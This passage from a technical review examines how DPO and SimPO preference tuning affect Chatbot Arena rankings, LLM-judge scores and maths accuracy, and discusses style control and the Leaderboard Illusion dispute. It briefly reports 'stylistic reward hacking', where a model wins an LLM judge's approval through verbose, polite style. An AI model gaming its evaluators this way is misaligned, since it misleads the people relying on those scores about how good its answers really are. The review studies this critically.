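Human votes aren't a length-free check, because voters may also favour long answers. Style control tries to remove that preference. The Arena's ordinary scores come from a logistic regression in which every model has one number for its strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added differences in style between the two answers, so that the probability of model A's answer beating model B's becomes

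$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\Big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The four features $f_k$ are the number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in an answer, and each coefficient $c_k$ measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. Dividing by the sum of the two answers' values makes the difference relative, so before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

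The style-controlled ranking uses only the models' strengths, as if both answers had the same style. All models share one set of style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval 2 fits a separate length coefficient for each model. A model therefore can't gain from a chance pattern in its own wins and losses, but the regression also can't detect whether one model's padding persuades people more than another's.

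LMSYS found that length had the largest effect of the style factors, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In a regression without length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between equally strong models, an advantage of about 43 Arena points.

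The style-controlled ranks suggest that length didn't produce the SimPO model's whole 24-point lead, though in principle it could have. The model's answers were 17% longer than the original's on AlpacaEval 2 and 27% longer on Arena-Hard. In the June 2025 table, the SimPO model is 18 places above the probable original without style control and 16 places above with it. The comparison is rough because the copy has no style-controlled scores and the difference in score between places varies across the table.

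Human votes give little support to claim (c), that open models match proprietary ones. The SimPO model scored well above Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with or without length control. But voters ranked Claude 3 Opus 16th and GPT-4 Turbo 11th in the table that LMSYS published a few weeks before the SimPO model reached 25th place. Style control raised them to 10th and 9th. It also lowered some proprietary models, including GPT-4o-mini (from 6th to 11th) and Grok-2-mini (from 6th to 18th), so it doesn't favour proprietary models as such.

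Like the AlpacaEval regression, style control is observational and can wrongly attribute the effects of quality to style. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make the answer both longer and better. The group planned randomised trials to measure the effects of style directly.

### The quarrel over the Arena's fairness

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and concluded that the ranking favours a few large companies. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena.

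First, a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result, which inflates its score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

The second complaint is about unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI models took part in so many votes that each company received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The third is that the Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters without announcing it, and 64% of those were open. When models leave the Arena at different times, they face different opponents and prompts, which can make the Bradley–Terry scores unreliable.

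Arena, as the organisation behind the site is now called, replied that any developer could test versions privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It promised to mark retired models and to label some scores as provisional.

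The two sides also argued about how much of the voting involved open models, but their figures are close once fully open-source models are included. Singh and colleagues count those separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, compared with 40.9% in the reply.

This dispute matters most for claim (c), because private testing and extra data would mainly help the proprietary models at the top. It has little effect on the comparison between the two Gemma models. If Google did choose Gemma-2-9B from several private versions, the original's score would be slightly too high and SimPO's improvement slightly too small. However, by the Arena's calculation, any such inflation should have disappeared after more than 57,000 votes.

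The complaint about retired models could apply to both entries. Neither gained any votes between 12 and 25 June 2025, so they were probably no longer being voted on by then. Their scores are based on different numbers of votes, collected over different periods.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark uses an LLM judge and no human votes. That is a fair defence of the Arena, but the result still shows that a developer with many Arena prompts could do much better on Arena-Hard. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO and SimPO didn't have this advantage over their starting models, because the preference prompts came from UltraFeedback.

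### Mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness

Some tests can be scored without a judge or a voter because each question has a known answer. Meng and colleagues ran six such tests on all their models. The table shows percentage scores for three: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

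| Starting model | Method | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | None | 28.1 | 60.1 | 40.4 |
| | DPO | 21.8 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| | SimPO | 22.2 | 59.2 | 50.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | None | 40.5 | 60.4 | 66.8 |
| | DPO | 40.3 | 60.5 | 66.7 |
| | SimPO | 35.3 | 60.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | None | 46.3 | 64.9 | 45.3 |
| | DPO | 38.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| | SimPO | 31.5 | 64.0 | 59.5 |
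| Llama-3-Instruct | None | 68.7 | 67.1 | 51.7 |
| | DPO | 49.8 | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| | SimPO | 50.7 | 65.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | DPO | 54.5 | 67.3 | 56.3 |
| | SimPO | 55.7 | 66.5 | 63.9 |

MMLU scores, which measure knowledge, never change by more than two points. TruthfulQA scores improve in nearly every row, by as much as 14 points, perhaps because the preference data rewards truthful answers. Math scores fall in every row. Llama-3-Instruct, the model that gave the best evidence for claim (a), loses the most. With the original labels, it lost 19 points on GSM8K under DPO and 18 under SimPO.

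SimPO has no general advantage over DPO on these tests. It usually does better on TruthfulQA, but on GSM8K it trails DPO by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct and by 7 on Llama-3-Base, and the two are about level elsewhere. On those two models, SimPO leads DPO in LC win rate but loses more in mathematics.

#### Why mathematics suffered

Meng and colleagues suggest the choice of training data, the training settings, mismatched chat templates, and the loss itself as possible causes. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. If a test program omits the markers or uses the wrong ones, a chat model may perform far below its ability. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that one Mistral model's average on LiveBench, a collection of tests with checkable answers, ranged from 3.8 to 14.1 depending on the template.

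A template mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation. Meng and colleagues also found the loss of accuracy when they used a different test program and gave the model no worked examples. Some other tuning methods hardly reduced accuracy on the same test when applied to the same Llama-3-Instruct model, which scored 67.4% on GSM8K after CPO and 64.6% after ORPO.

Both of these methods include a supervised term for the preferred answer, whereas DPO and SimPO only have to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which they can do while making both less likely. This is especially risky in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ in a single token. If the preferred answer is "2 + 2 = 4" and the rejected one is "2 + 2 = 5", almost everything the model learns to avoid in the wrong answer is also in the right one.

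Meng and colleagues tested the remedy by adding a supervised term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering most of the earlier loss, but the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, erasing almost half of the earlier gain.

Adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, gives a better trade-off. The table below shows results from the second test program, with the Gemma models for comparison.

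| Model | AlpacaEval 2, LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| With SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| With SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| With SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| With DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| With SimPO (released model) | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

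At the middle learning rate, Llama-3-Instruct gained 18.6 points of LC win rate and lost only 1.5 points in mathematics. Doubling the rate added another 9 points of LC win rate but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20 points and the MMLU score by 7. Two thirds of the total gain therefore came with little loss in accuracy. Anyone choosing between the runs by AlpacaEval score alone would have picked the one with the higher rate, despite these losses.

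Gemma 2 had no such trade-off. Its scores on both tests stayed within about a point of the original model's under DPO and SimPO, and changing SimPO's learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues could say only that the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models must differ in some underlying way. According to the figures in their model card, the SimPO version's answers were about 14% shorter than the original's on both tests, although its answers to chat prompts were longer.

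### What judges reward and what DPO changes

Feuer and colleagues asked more generally whether success with LLM judges carries over to tests with known answers. They first changed the Arena-Hard judge's instructions so that it scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness.

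These correlations don't prove that style causes the verdict. The judge gives all the scores in one reply, so its overall impression may influence each of them, and a model that writes well is often more accurate too. In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered their highest-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
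|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One factual error in each answer | 13% |
| Much more concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A judge that deducts five times as much for brevity as for a factual error is a poor guide to accuracy. But the comparison exaggerates the judge's bias toward longer answers. GPT-4o-mini shortened the answers by removing helpful tips, commentary and code comments, so they also lost content. The errors could also be easy to miss. In one example, a page-long answer about building a chatbot is correct except for a single line that recommends inconsistent data formats.

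The team then assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks. It has 152,380 test items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test three versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Each version had been fine-tuned on a different set of example answers.

| Example answers | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
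| Tülu 2 mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by half in one case and more than doubled it in the other two. World knowledge scores fell by one to two points each time, more than the half-point margin of error. Safety improved a little in two cases and clearly in the third. Instruction-following scores rose twice and fell once, but their margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

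The answers that Feuer and colleagues altered came from the Magpie model with DPO. The team describes this model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and calls the resulting success with the judge "stylistic reward hacking". This fits the large rise on Arena-Hard, but the model also made the largest gain in safety, so it learned more than style.

A further comparison started from the UltraChat model and covered five methods, though not SimPO. R-DPO, which penalises length, and plain DPO scored within 0.3 points of each other on world knowledge, instruction following and Arena-Hard, so penalising length didn't prevent the loss of knowledge. ORPO, which includes a supervised term, slightly improved both knowledge and instruction following but lost almost 5 points in safety. Small differences in this comparison aren't very reliable, because the starting model scores 4.4 on Arena-Hard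 instead of 9.2, and DPO lowers safety instead of raising it.

### Twenty variants on school mathematics

Preference tuning need not reduce performance in mathematics if the preference pairs are about mathematics. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, using preference pairs that the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models being tuned had generated on GSM8K's training problems. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, using a different random seed each time, and tested it on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

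No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, to 0.0026, because each of the 19 comparisons with DPO could produce a false positive. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% (p = 0.013). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, with 38.2%.

This doesn't show that the losses are interchangeable, because a test that a 4-point gain fails would also miss an advantage of a point or two. The spread between seeds is also hard to interpret. A bug fed the data to the model in the same order whatever the seed, and for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. SimPO again finished last, at 38.7%, compared with 49.1% for DPO.

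SimPO probably did poorly more because of its settings than its design. Li states that every variant ran with its published defaults, but the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. Since $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, that difference has to reach $\gamma/\beta$ before the preferred answer clears the margin. With Li's values, the required difference is 5, which means a typical token of the preferred answer has to be about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. In Meng and colleagues' four main settings, the required difference was between 0.12 and 0.8, which corresponds to a probability ratio of 1.1 to 2.2. Li's version of SimPO therefore kept pushing the two answers apart long after a run with the recommended settings would have eased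 off.

With the same settings, SimPO went from worst at the smaller sizes to best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale. But GSM8K scores also depend on how the test program finds the answer in the text, and the two methods of doing so disagree:

| Size | Model | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| | SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 |
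| 3B | Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Strict matching accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible extraction looks for a number anywhere in the text. At 7B, SimPO leads DPO by 2 points under strict matching and trails it by 4 under flexible extraction. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of very reliable formatting. It could also mean that the model answered correctly and then kept writing, so flexible extraction picked up a later number.

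The 3B results show why strict scores shouldn't be read as a measure of mathematical ability. The starting model got 63% of the problems right but put only 11% of its answers in the required format. DPO raised the strict score by 6 points but lowered the flexible score by 20, so someone looking only at strict scores would see an improvement even though the model had become much worse at finding the answer.

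For claim (b), the study adds little to the better-tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found DPO slightly ahead of SimPO in mathematics. It is more useful as evidence that these methods have little effect outside their training task. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19 points on GSM8K but only about half a point on MATH, a set of competition problems, where SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5%. The methods' averages on three tests of general reasoning were within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

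### Do these tests measure helpfulness?

GSM8K and MMLU don't measure whether a model can draft a clear letter of complaint that suits the user's situation. Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback mostly teaches a model which of two answers people or judges would rather read. There was little reason to expect this to add knowledge, so a flat MMLU score is not evidence against the gains in the earlier sections.

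Feuer and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that a model needs factual knowledge to answer truthfully, and that a model that understands instructions correctly is always at least as helpful as one that doesn't, other things being equal. This is reasonable, but other things are rarely equal. Two models may give the same correct facts within the same word limit, yet one may explain them better. A test that checks only the facts or the word count would score them the same.

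A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a flat score. People ask chat models to do math, and the released SimPO version of Llama-3-Instruct scores about 20 percentage points lower than the original on school math problems. AlpacaEval 2 showed only an improvement for the same model. Tests with checkable answers are therefore good at exposing damage that judges overlook, though they can't confirm that chat answers have become more helpful.

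Human votes come closer to measuring helpfulness, but voters may miss a mistake in a confident answer. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena scores correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, both collections of tests with known answers. For Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that human votes track performance on such tests more closely than the LLM judge's verdicts do.
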